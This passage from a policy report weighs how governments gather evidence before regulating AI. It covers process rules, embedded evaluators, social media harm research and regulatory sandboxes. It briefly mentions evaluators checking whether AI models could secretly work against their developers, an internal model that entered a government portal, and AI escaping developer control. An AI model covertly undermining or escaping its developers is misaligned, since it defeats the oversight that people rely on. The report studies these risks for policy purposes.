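The Commission can also ask for information instead of waiting for a report. Its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, and it issued its first binding information requests that month. A company that gives a wrong or misleading answer risks a fine. These requests work best for topics that officials already know about, such as how a developer tested a released model. But in June, no official in Canberra had any reason to ask OpenAI about a statistics website. The Commission must also protect trade secrets in the answers, so outsiders will learn from them mainly through what it later decides or publishes.

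### Rules whose first aim is evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty, the usual argument for delay, can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to postpone a substantive rule. They argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

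Casper and colleagues base their argument on the claim that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and technology firms employ or fund many of the researchers. Years of safe operation can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A government that waits for proof from this evidence will tend to overlook harms that are hard to measure, that have no precedent or that companies prefer not to discuss. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay action. This is a reason to look closely at who is asking for delay, but it does not show that any particular request is insincere.

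They propose 15 goals, several of which bear directly on the Medicare case:

- Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government whether or not they planned to release them, which would cover an internal model like the one that entered the portal.
- They would have independent outsiders assess the risks and report what access and methods they used.
- They would monitor deployed systems and report periodically on their uses and effects.
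- They would report substantial incidents promptly, and the law would protect employees who reported violations.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union on 15 goals. Only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents. By their count, it fully met nine of the goals, while the United States, Britain and Canada each met one, which was to have a government institute for AI safety.

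Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise companies not to write down possible dangers, because an opponent may later use the documents in court. A developer that must report whatever it finds has a similar reason not to look. In the example, suppose the reporting duty raises t from 0.5 to 0.9 but also lowers f, the chance that the developer finds the danger, from 0.8 to 0.5. Then q is only 0.45 and waiting costs 41, so the government should again regulate at once. For this reason, they want a duty to assess risks and document the results, and would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

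Australia's review tries to address the same problem by protecting companies that disclose incidents. It suggests protections similar to the country's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company shares about a cyberattack. But the review also asks officials to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. That offence could discourage disclosure, since a prompt report could become evidence for a prosecution. How much companies tell the new regulator will depend on whether the protections or the offence are stronger in the final law.

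### The California Report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sums up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their systems to standards that policymakers set, and outsiders would check the safety claims.

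Because the science of testing AI is immature, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms already observed. They find that AI companies have no settled norms for transparency and are opaque about their training data, security, tests before release and effects after it. Their report recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside evaluators, who might otherwise fear being sued for probing a system. It also recommends a system for reporting harm after release, similar to those for medicines. Existing agencies could then act on some of these harm reports without any new law on AI.

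The report takes no position on any particular bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, includes several of its ideas. The law follows less of the report's advice on outside checks. It mainly requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, whereas Bommasani and colleagues noted that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits.

The agreement between the two papers is significant because their writers had earlier disagreed. Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Li Fei-Fei, who all worked on the California Report, had signed an article saying that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised that article for offering goals too vague to act on. Yet both groups support disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports now. Their remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence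 a government needs before it restricts AI itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model for a short time. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators might notice a danger during training. In the Medicare case, noticing it then would have shortened the longest delay.

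Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and pays it for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

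On 15 October Anthropic added six independent evaluators from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes their terms. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no access to customer data or legal advice, and generally none to the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

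OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge, since each evaluator gets only what OpenAI thinks its task requires. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

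That restriction matters because employees often know where the problems are. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less.

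Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order changes, whereas METR can only publish. The two arrangements also differ in scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The pledges have led to real access within about two months, but they remain voluntary.

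### Costs, secrets and staff

The most common objection to evidence-seeking rules is that they burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation costs much less than limits on what a company may sell, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures on their list. The cost argument is true of writing reports but less true of gathering the information they contain. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day searching for past incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors to cover about 50 petabytes of data. A year at that rate would cost over $180 million, far more than a small developer could afford. Size thresholds like California's deal with part of the problem, but they mean regulators learn less about smaller companies.

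In the example, the government's best choice without a reporting duty is to regulate now at a cost of 40. A reporting duty lets it wait instead, which lowers the cost to 35.6. As a rough estimate, the duty is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 4.4, about a tenth of the cost of the rule it lets the government postpone. It may be worth nothing if it also discourages developers from looking for danger.

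Some developers also worry that information collected now will later be used to justify stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that it may, but point out that policymakers would then be acting on evidence, as supporters of evidence-based policy ask.

A more practical difficulty is that developers want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic withholds its models' design from METR partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Casper and colleagues propose giving regulators the complete documents and the public an edited version, and SB 53 likewise lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. This protects the companies, but other researchers cannot check conclusions that rest on the missing parts.

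Security can be a reason to delay publication but is rarely a reason to keep information from the government. OpenAI's email explained how to make the Medicare server follow outside instructions, so publishing it before the portal closed would have helped attackers. Until the company sent the email, however, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

The hardest problem may be how regulators handle the reports they receive. Test results are hard to interpret, as researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) confirm, so a regulator needs experts who can judge what a company's results mean. In the Medicare case, nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and technical staff needed four more days to confirm one fairly simple flaw. The agency had still not contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a minister's aide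 asked whether it had. More reports would improve the government's chance of learning in time only if it also had the staff to read them and a rule on who else must be told.

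## Social media: a precedent for slow learning from deployment

Social media is a good test of the claim that wide use of a technology reveals its harms in time to act. In September 2006, Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over. By 2009, 73% of American teenagers who went online used social networking sites, according to the Pew Research Center's *Social Media and Mobile Internet Use Among Teens and Young Adults* (2010). Instagram launched in 2010, and smartphones soon let teenagers use these services all day.

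The limit of 13 came from a 1998 US privacy law that required companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data about younger children. Platforms mostly enforced it by asking users how old they were. All 50 US states have since introduced stricter measures, but many met legal obstacles, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026). Australia was the first country to require platforms to keep younger teenagers from holding accounts, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban*. Its parliament set a minimum age of 16 in November 2024. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025, about 16 years after the Pew survey, while researchers still disagreed about how much harm social media does.

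### What surveys show

Most of the early evidence came from surveys that asked teenagers how they felt and how much time they spent online. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed answers from 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they use and which background factors they hold constant. Orben and Przybylski ran all the versions they could and examined the full range of results. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower wellbeing, a negative association nearly equal to that for regularly eating potatoes. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing.

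An effect that explains 0.4% of the variation can still matter. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users of social media, and 14% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of light users. Heavy use then explains about 0.4% of the variation in depression, but there are four more cases per 100 heavy users than per 100 light users.

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) objected in *Underestimating digital media harm* that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They later repeated the analysis for girls' use of social media alone and found correlations with poor mental health of roughly 0.1 to 0.25, or about 1% to 6% of the variation. Much of the dispute over numbers was therefore about which media and which groups to average together.

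A correlation between social media use and poor mental health does not show which came first, since unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, reduced this problem by comparing teenagers' social media use in one year with their mental health in the next. They used data on about 1,200 Australian children followed since 2012. *Why Early Adolescence Matters*, from the Royal Children's Hospital, reports that more than two hours of use a day was associated with about six more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers, with the greatest added risk at ages 12 and 13. A preprint, *The effects of social media on adolescent mental health*, made the comparison with less than an hour a day and found negligible differences for anxiety and self-harm. Trouble at home could still raise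 both social media use and later depression, and this design cannot entirely rule that out.

### Experiments with Facebook

Some of the best evidence on cause comes from Facebook's staged spread across American colleges, which began at Harvard in 2004 and continued over the next two years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that other researchers have found for job loss. Because Facebook reached a whole college at once, the estimate includes its effects on students' social lives and on people who did not join.

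Other researchers paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for several weeks. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and paid a random subset of those who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. People who deactivated also knew less about the news and held less polarised views. In a much larger trial before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that deactivating for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. People in both trials knew whether they had deactivated, so some may have reported the improvement they expected.

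Reviewers who pool such trials get different answers. Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an effect size of 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed trials lasting a day or less, in which people may feel withdrawal, with trials lasting weeks. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) estimated that cutting down improves wellbeing by about 0.17. Most participants in these trials were adults or college students, so the trials provide little direct evidence about 12-year-olds.

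These estimates are all small, but detecting them did not require billions of users. A randomised trial of about 4,300 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.085. Researchers with the money and a reason to look could have run one in 2007.

### What Meta knew

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. On one slide, the company's researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, replied that girls with most other problems more often said Instagram helped than hurt, that some of the figures came from only about 40 teenagers, and that the research did not measure cause and effect. These objections were reasonable, since a teenager may not know how Instagram has affected her, but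 Meta could have run a better study more easily than anyone else.

According to a court filing by American school districts, which Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study in which people stopped using its platforms for a week. Those who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The company says the method was flawed, and the filing gives only its opponents' account. The reported result still agrees with the published experiments, so publishing it would probably have strengthened the evidence five years earlier.

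In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its products to settle a lawsuit over features that allegedly addicted young people, Internazionale reports. American social media companies have settled such lawsuits without admitting wrongdoing, so researchers cannot tell from the payments whether the products caused the harm.

### Why billions of users did not settle the question

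Social media spread so widely that hardly any non-users are left to compare users with. A study for the Australian government found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The other 4% are too few and too unusual for a good comparison. The same may become true of workers who do not use AI.

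The product also kept changing. The Facebook that Braghieri and colleagues studied was mainly a set of profiles that students opened on a computer. By the time they published, teenagers were watching videos chosen by an algorithm on their phones. A finding about the first product may not apply to the second. Gan models the same loss of old knowledge in AI safety research.

Effects on groups are especially hard to measure. A teenager who quits Instagram on her own may sleep better but miss her friends' plans, a loss she may avoid if her whole class quits. Suppose that a teenager's own use lowers her wellbeing by 0.10, her classmates' use lowers it by another 0.10, and being the only one offline lowers it by 0.08. A trial that pays her alone to quit would show a gain of 0.02, but each student would gain 0.20 if the whole class quit together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found some evidence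 of this pattern in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave.

Much of the evidence existed years before outsiders could see it, partly because companies held the data and partly because academic research is slow.

| Evidence | When the behaviour took place | Published or disclosed |
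|---|---|---|
| Facebook's spread through US colleges | 2004–2006 | 2022 |
| Instagram's internal surveys of teenagers | 2019–2020 | 2021, by a leak |
| Meta's one-week deactivation study | 2020 | 2025, in a court filing |
| Deactivation before the 2020 election | 2020 | 2025 |

People also disagreed about what to count as harm. Average wellbeing might barely change while a few children suffer badly, and most of the studies above measure averages. In the Australian government's study, about 14% of the children had experienced grooming behaviour, and more than half had experienced cyberbullying or similar abuse. A government could act on grooming without knowing whether Instagram lowers the average teenager's mood. Meta's public reports measured how often people saw posts that broke its rules. But when its staff asked users in 2021 about their experiences, about one in eight of those aged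 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, according to a lawsuit by US states.

### Haidt and his critics

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness after about 2010. In the United States, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt points out that similar rises began around the same time in several other English-speaking countries, which makes a purely American cause unlikely. He also thinks trials on individuals understate the harm, because social media changed childhood for everyone, including children who did not use it.

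Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for Nature in *The great rewiring* (2024). She argues that most of his evidence is correlational, and that young people who already have problems use social media more. She cites research by Vuorre and Przybylski (2023), who found no sign across 72 countries that wellbeing fell as Facebook spread. Odgers suspects that violence, discrimination and economic hardship matter more, and worries that blaming phones will divert money from mental health care. Haidt replies that none of these causes explains the timing in so many countries.

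If heavy use adds six cases of depression per 100 teenagers, the figure from the cohort study, and half of all girls had moved from light to heavy use, depression would have risen by about three percentage points. The American rise was 17 points, although the two measures of depression differ, so the comparison is rough. Odgers is therefore right that studies of individuals do not account for most of the trend. Group effects could account for more of it, as Haidt believes, but few studies can detect them.

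Haidt and Odgers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The US Surgeon General's office concluded in 2023 that there was not enough evidence to decide whether social media was sufficiently safe for children. Haidt sees that as a reason for limits, since he thinks they would do little harm if he is wrong. Odgers thinks limits would do harm, because some young people find friends and support online that they lack elsewhere.

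### Australia's rule as a test

Australia legislated before the dispute was settled. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, proposed a state ban after his wife read Haidt's book and urged him to act, and the national government followed. Ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, must now take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

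The government adopted the rule to protect children and also planned how to measure its results. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and their parents shortly before the rule took effect. eSafety and outside researchers led by Stanford University's Social Media Lab will follow them for two years. eSafety also plans to link the surveys to school test results and to Medicare and prescription records, according to its *eSafety begins evaluation of Australia’s world-first social media minimum age*. These records may show changes in health that children do not report. The table gives results for 803 children aged 10 to 15. The messaging figure comes from Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, and the rest come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026).

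| | Just before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who did not know that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

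Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The eSafety Commissioner thinks it is too early to judge whether the policy can work, because platforms have not yet created the conditions for it to have an effect. The Commissioner's survey also has no comparison group, so some of the changes may be due to the season or to the children getting older.

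Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups are much alike, except that the age limit covers only the younger one, so a sudden difference in social media use at 16 would probably be due to the rule. Among 408 teenagers, the researchers found no clear jump in use at 16, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months.

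That null result contains very little information. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to 16 for the analysis of daily use, and the 95% interval runs from a 92-point difference in one direction to an 83-point difference in the other. Barnes and colleagues had planned for a sample that could detect a fall from 90% to 45%. Their simpler figures suggest a possible effect, since daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The 18-point gap between these changes could be partly due to the rule, or to older teenagers using social media more as they grow up.

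Weak enforcement also makes it hard to learn whether social media harms children. Suppose giving up an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, as deactivation did for American adults. If the rule makes one child in ten give up an account, average wellbeing rises by only 0.009. A simple comparison would need about 190,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Linked government records might cover enough children, but a survey of 800 cannot. If mental health does not improve by 2027, critics may conclude that social media was harmless, even though the rule had barely reduced its use.

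Officials learned much faster from the evaluation how platforms were complying. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the regulator's first major report, according to Social Media Today, but surveys later showed that many children still had one. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?*. Stricter checks could have a larger effect, since visits to pornographic sites in Britain fell by 30 to 50% after age checks began there. But the new laws also mean that researchers are now evaluating a different rule from the one they started with.

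The rule also makes some research harder. In *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*, O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) warn that scientists, who often recruit participants aged 13 to 15 through social media, will now have to rely more on schools and parents, who may screen out some teenagers.

Later results should be more informative. Barnes and colleagues planned a 12-month survey for December 2026, and the government's review of the law is due to begin in 2027. Bilston, Brown and colleagues are measuring young adolescents four times to see whether the rule affects their mental health (*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, 2026). Britain expects to introduce a similar rule in spring 2027, and researchers there have £9.3 million to study more than 300,000 young people, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh study to test mental health impact of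 under-16s social media ban*. The Welsh team will start measuring before the rule takes effect.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or comfort, are the closest parallel. Any harm to young users would probably build up gradually, the developers hold the conversation records, and the systems change every few months. Friends may also influence one another's use. A student who writes her own essays while her classmates use AI may get worse marks, so a trial that took AI away from a few students would measure something different from a school-wide limit. Australian officials have begun collecting evidence on this earlier than they did for social media, because their surveys of children already ask about AI chatbots. A bill that passed Australia's lower house in October 2026 would also require platforms to protect children from chatbots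 that encourage emotional dependence, as 정 reports in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*

The history of social media suggests that q, the chance that conclusive evidence arrives while a government waits, is low for harms like these. No such evidence arrived in the 19 years between Facebook's opening to the general public and Australia's rule. If the yearly chance was constant, it was probably below 15%, because a higher chance would have produced conclusive evidence in that time in more than 95% of cases. At 15% a year, the chance of getting it within five years is about 55%, barely above the 50% that made waiting worthwhile in the invented example of an AI rule. At 5% a year, it is 23%.

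Social media is only one case, and people cite it because learning about its harms was slow. People discover the harms of some other products sooner. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors had linked it to severe birth defects by 1961, largely because such defects were otherwise so rare. AI harms that have a distinctive pattern or leave a log, like the intrusion into Hugging Face, are also likely to be discovered quickly.

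Social media also gives some support to people who favour waiting. If the average effect is as small as the experiments suggest, the long delay did less damage than many parents fear, and a strict limit in 2009 might have denied teenagers some benefits. But that argument depends on harm building up gradually, so that a government that acts late can still prevent some of it. It does not apply to an AI system that could escape its developer's control or help somebody cause an epidemic, because later rules or product changes could not repair the damage.

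## Regulatory sandboxes and pilot rules

Australia's age limit applied to every child under 16 at once, which left researchers with few good comparisons. A government can instead change a rule for a few firms and watch what happens before deciding whether to change it for the rest. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under relaxed or adapted rules, for a limited time and under supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees banks and other financial firms, announced the first one in 2015. About 50 countries had followed by 2020.

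Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, describe how the FCA's scheme works:

1. **Application.** A firm describes its product, how it will test it and how it will protect or compensate customers if something goes wrong.
2. **Admission.** The FCA picks firms whose product is new, would benefit consumers and needs the regulator's help. It has taken them in groups of about 25.
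3. **Adapted rules.** The firm gets a restricted authorisation, which lets it sell to a limited set of customers.
4. **Supervision.** A case officer helps to design the test and explains the rules, and the firm reports regularly for six months.
5. **Exit.** The firm submits a final report. It then usually applies for a permanent authorisation, though some firms rethink their business.

Schemes for AI differ mainly in how far they adapt the rules. Some only explain the law, others postpone penalties, and a few would suspend a legal requirement during the test.

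Firms accept supervision in a regulatory sandbox in return for relaxed rules. A firm that faces no rules can launch without asking anyone, so it has little reason to join. A government that makes no rules for AI therefore gives up most of its power to run this kind of experiment, except where older laws, such as those on licensing therapists, already apply.

### Three purposes

Sandboxes can help firms, teach firms the law, or teach regulators about risk. Supporters often mention these aims together, but each needs a different measure of success. For helping firms, the measure is how much money they raise or how soon they launch, and for teaching them the law, it is how often they later break it. A regulator has learned about risk only if its estimate of some harm has changed.

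A sandbox can get products to market sooner without teaching the regulator much. After six months of giving legal advice, for example, the regulator may have learned only which rules the firm found confusing. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes a scheme mostly of this kind. Officials help businesses with difficult legal questions before launch, and an exit report records the lessons. The aim is to speed up market access.

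### What the British sandbox achieved

Cornelli and colleagues tested whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups by April 2019. The researchers excluded large companies and those with incomplete records, then tracked the fundraising of the remaining 56 from 2014 to mid-2019. Because the groups entered at different dates, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that had not yet entered but would also pass the FCA's selection.

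Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising money in any one quarter rose by about half, from 6.1% to 9.2%. A second comparison matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and found almost the same increase in capital. The 15% figure is less reliable than the figure for the chance of raising money, because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters and this type of estimate depends on how the calculation treats zeros. However, Cornelli and colleagues report that other methods gave similar results.

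Funding rose in the first quarter after firms entered the sandbox, before the six-month tests had ended, so investors were probably responding to the FCA's decision to admit a firm rather than to anything the test had revealed. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less than others, which suggests that the case officers' legal advice was useful.

A revised summary of the paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), adds that entering the sandbox improved firms' survival and increased their patenting. None of these outcomes measures harm. Cornelli and colleagues write that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. A lender that raises more money and survives longer may be treating its customers well, or it may be selling more bad loans. The best evidence on sandboxes thus shows that one of them helped firms, but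 not whether the regulator learned anything about risk.

### Sandboxes for AI

**European Union.** The AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox, originally by August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The amendments also allow the Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole EU (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

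The Act still applies inside the sandbox, but under Article 57 authorities do not fine a firm that violates the Act while following the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith. Each test ends with an exit report. In the text adopted in 2024, the Commission can see that report only if the firm agrees, and the public can see it only if both the firm and the national authority agree. Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, so some general lessons should still become public.

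Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in July 2024. In December it signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, a company whose chatbot offers mental health support to teenagers through their schools. The agreement left Utah's licensing law for therapists in place, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company has 30 days to correct the problem if the app strays into conversations that require a licence. In return, the company must protect students' data and refer severe cases to trusted adults.

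Zachary Boyd of the AI office told Fierce Healthcare (*Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*) that he expected ElizaChat to start with a small group of students and expand as it met safety standards. Utah Business (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company was working with school districts in five states. This growth is evidence of demand for the product, but not of whether students were better or worse off.

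Utah did change its law in 2025, when it passed HB 452, which limits how mental health chatbots use personal information and requires them to make certain disclosures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), suppliers gain some legal protection if they follow a written policy, which must include involving licensed therapists and testing the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards. But the state enacted the law within about four months of signing the ElizaChat agreement, so the law probably resulted far more from the office's talks with health providers and companies, which MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* describes, than from the pilot. The office also told legislators that about 5% of Utah's therapists reported harm to clients from AI, according to slides published by the Utah Legislature, but a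 government can collect that kind of evidence without a sandbox.

**Texas.** Since January 2026, approved firms in Texas can test AI systems without the state licence or registration they would otherwise need, under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. Tests can last up to 36 months, and firms must report every quarter on performance, risks and what they did to reduce them (Ogletree Deakins, a law firm). The state could learn a good deal from those reports if firms describe risks in a comparable way. But the state was slow to set up the scheme. An official told a board meeting in 2026 that nobody had yet been appointed to the AI council that the law created to advise on it, Government Technology reported.

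**United Kingdom.** In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab that would modify regulations for firms testing AI products. According to the law firm Wiggin, it intended to rule out changes to certain protections, including those for safety, consumers and workers. Ministers have so far launched only an advisory version, starting with legal services. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* states that legal requirements stay the same, so firms mostly learn about existing law.

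The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes a power to relax rules that depends on a planned bill. Officials would identify a law that obstructs innovation, firms would test products without it, and ministers could propose making the change permanent if the results were good. Officials could stop a test that looked dangerous, but the plan has no step for tightening a rule if the results are bad. This design can help remove unnecessary rules, but it is a poor way to find out which new ones are needed.

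In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply to a White House office for waivers from federal regulations. Waivers would last two years and be renewable up to ten, and firms would have to report harm within 72 hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. Critics quoted by Biometric Update point out that a waiver would take effect automatically if the responsible agency did not act within 90 days, and that the White House office could overrule an agency that refused. An agency without enough staff to respond in time would therefore lose its chance to decide what a test should measure. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025 (LegiSletter's *S. 2750*).

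| Scheme | Relief for firms | Evidence it requires | Has a rule changed because of a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No fines for breaches in good faith | Exit reports, public only by agreement | Too early in most countries |
| Utah | 30 days to correct breaches (ElizaChat) | Terms set in each agreement | Probably not; the 2025 law came too soon |
| Texas | No state licence or registration | Quarterly reports from firms | Too early |
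| UK | Advice only; waivers planned | Evaluation planned | No; the powers were still a proposal in July 2026 |
| US bill | Waivers from federal regulations | Notice of harm within 72 hours | No; the bill has not passed |

### Why courts can discourage pilots

A government can also learn by imposing a new rule for a trial period. In the United States, judges may make this difficult because they can strike down a regulation if the agency has not properly weighed its costs and benefits. A federal appeals court did this in 2011 to a rule on how shareholders nominate company directors. Spitzer and Talley (2014) explain in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation* that this scrutiny has arguably discouraged agencies from counting what they would learn from a provisional rule among its benefits.

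A judge who ignores the option to abandon a rule can reject one worth trying. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year and has a 0.4 probability of bringing benefits of 20 a year, and otherwise brings none. Its expected value is −2 a year, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the agency adopts the rule for one year, learns whether it works, and keeps it for five more years only if it does, the first year is worth −2 and the later years are worth 0.4 × 5 × 10 = 20, for a total of 18.

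Instead of running a trial, the agency can study the question before it acts, which Spitzer and Talley call analytic learning. If a one-year study costs 1 and has a probability a of giving the answer, it is worth 20a − 1. A trial that is certain to give a clear answer is worth 18, so the study beats it only if a is above 0.95. If the trial's chance of giving a clear answer is b, it is worth 20b − 2, and it does more harm than good when b is below 0.1.

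Spitzer and Talley conclude from their model of regulators and courts that there is "no principled basis" for dismissing experiments, and that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too resistant. Both errors are easy to make in the example, since the regulator may assume that b is 1 while the judge acts as if it were 0. A legislature can avoid part of the dispute by ordering the trial itself, as Texas did with its sandbox.

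### What makes a pilot informative

Britain ran a careful pilot in the early 2000s before deciding whether farmers could grow crops genetically modified to tolerate weedkiller. Researchers used roughly 60 to 70 fields for each crop, planted half of each field with the modified variety and half with an ordinary one, and counted the weeds and insects. The results, published in 2003, showed that wildlife did worse with the modified beet and oilseed rape and better with the modified maize, and the government's decisions followed that pattern. But farmers had treated much of the ordinary maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the EU was about to ban, so the maize comparison would soon be out of date. AI pilots are likely to have this problem more often, because the alternatives change every few months.

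Five features made the crop trials useful, and an AI pilot needs them too.

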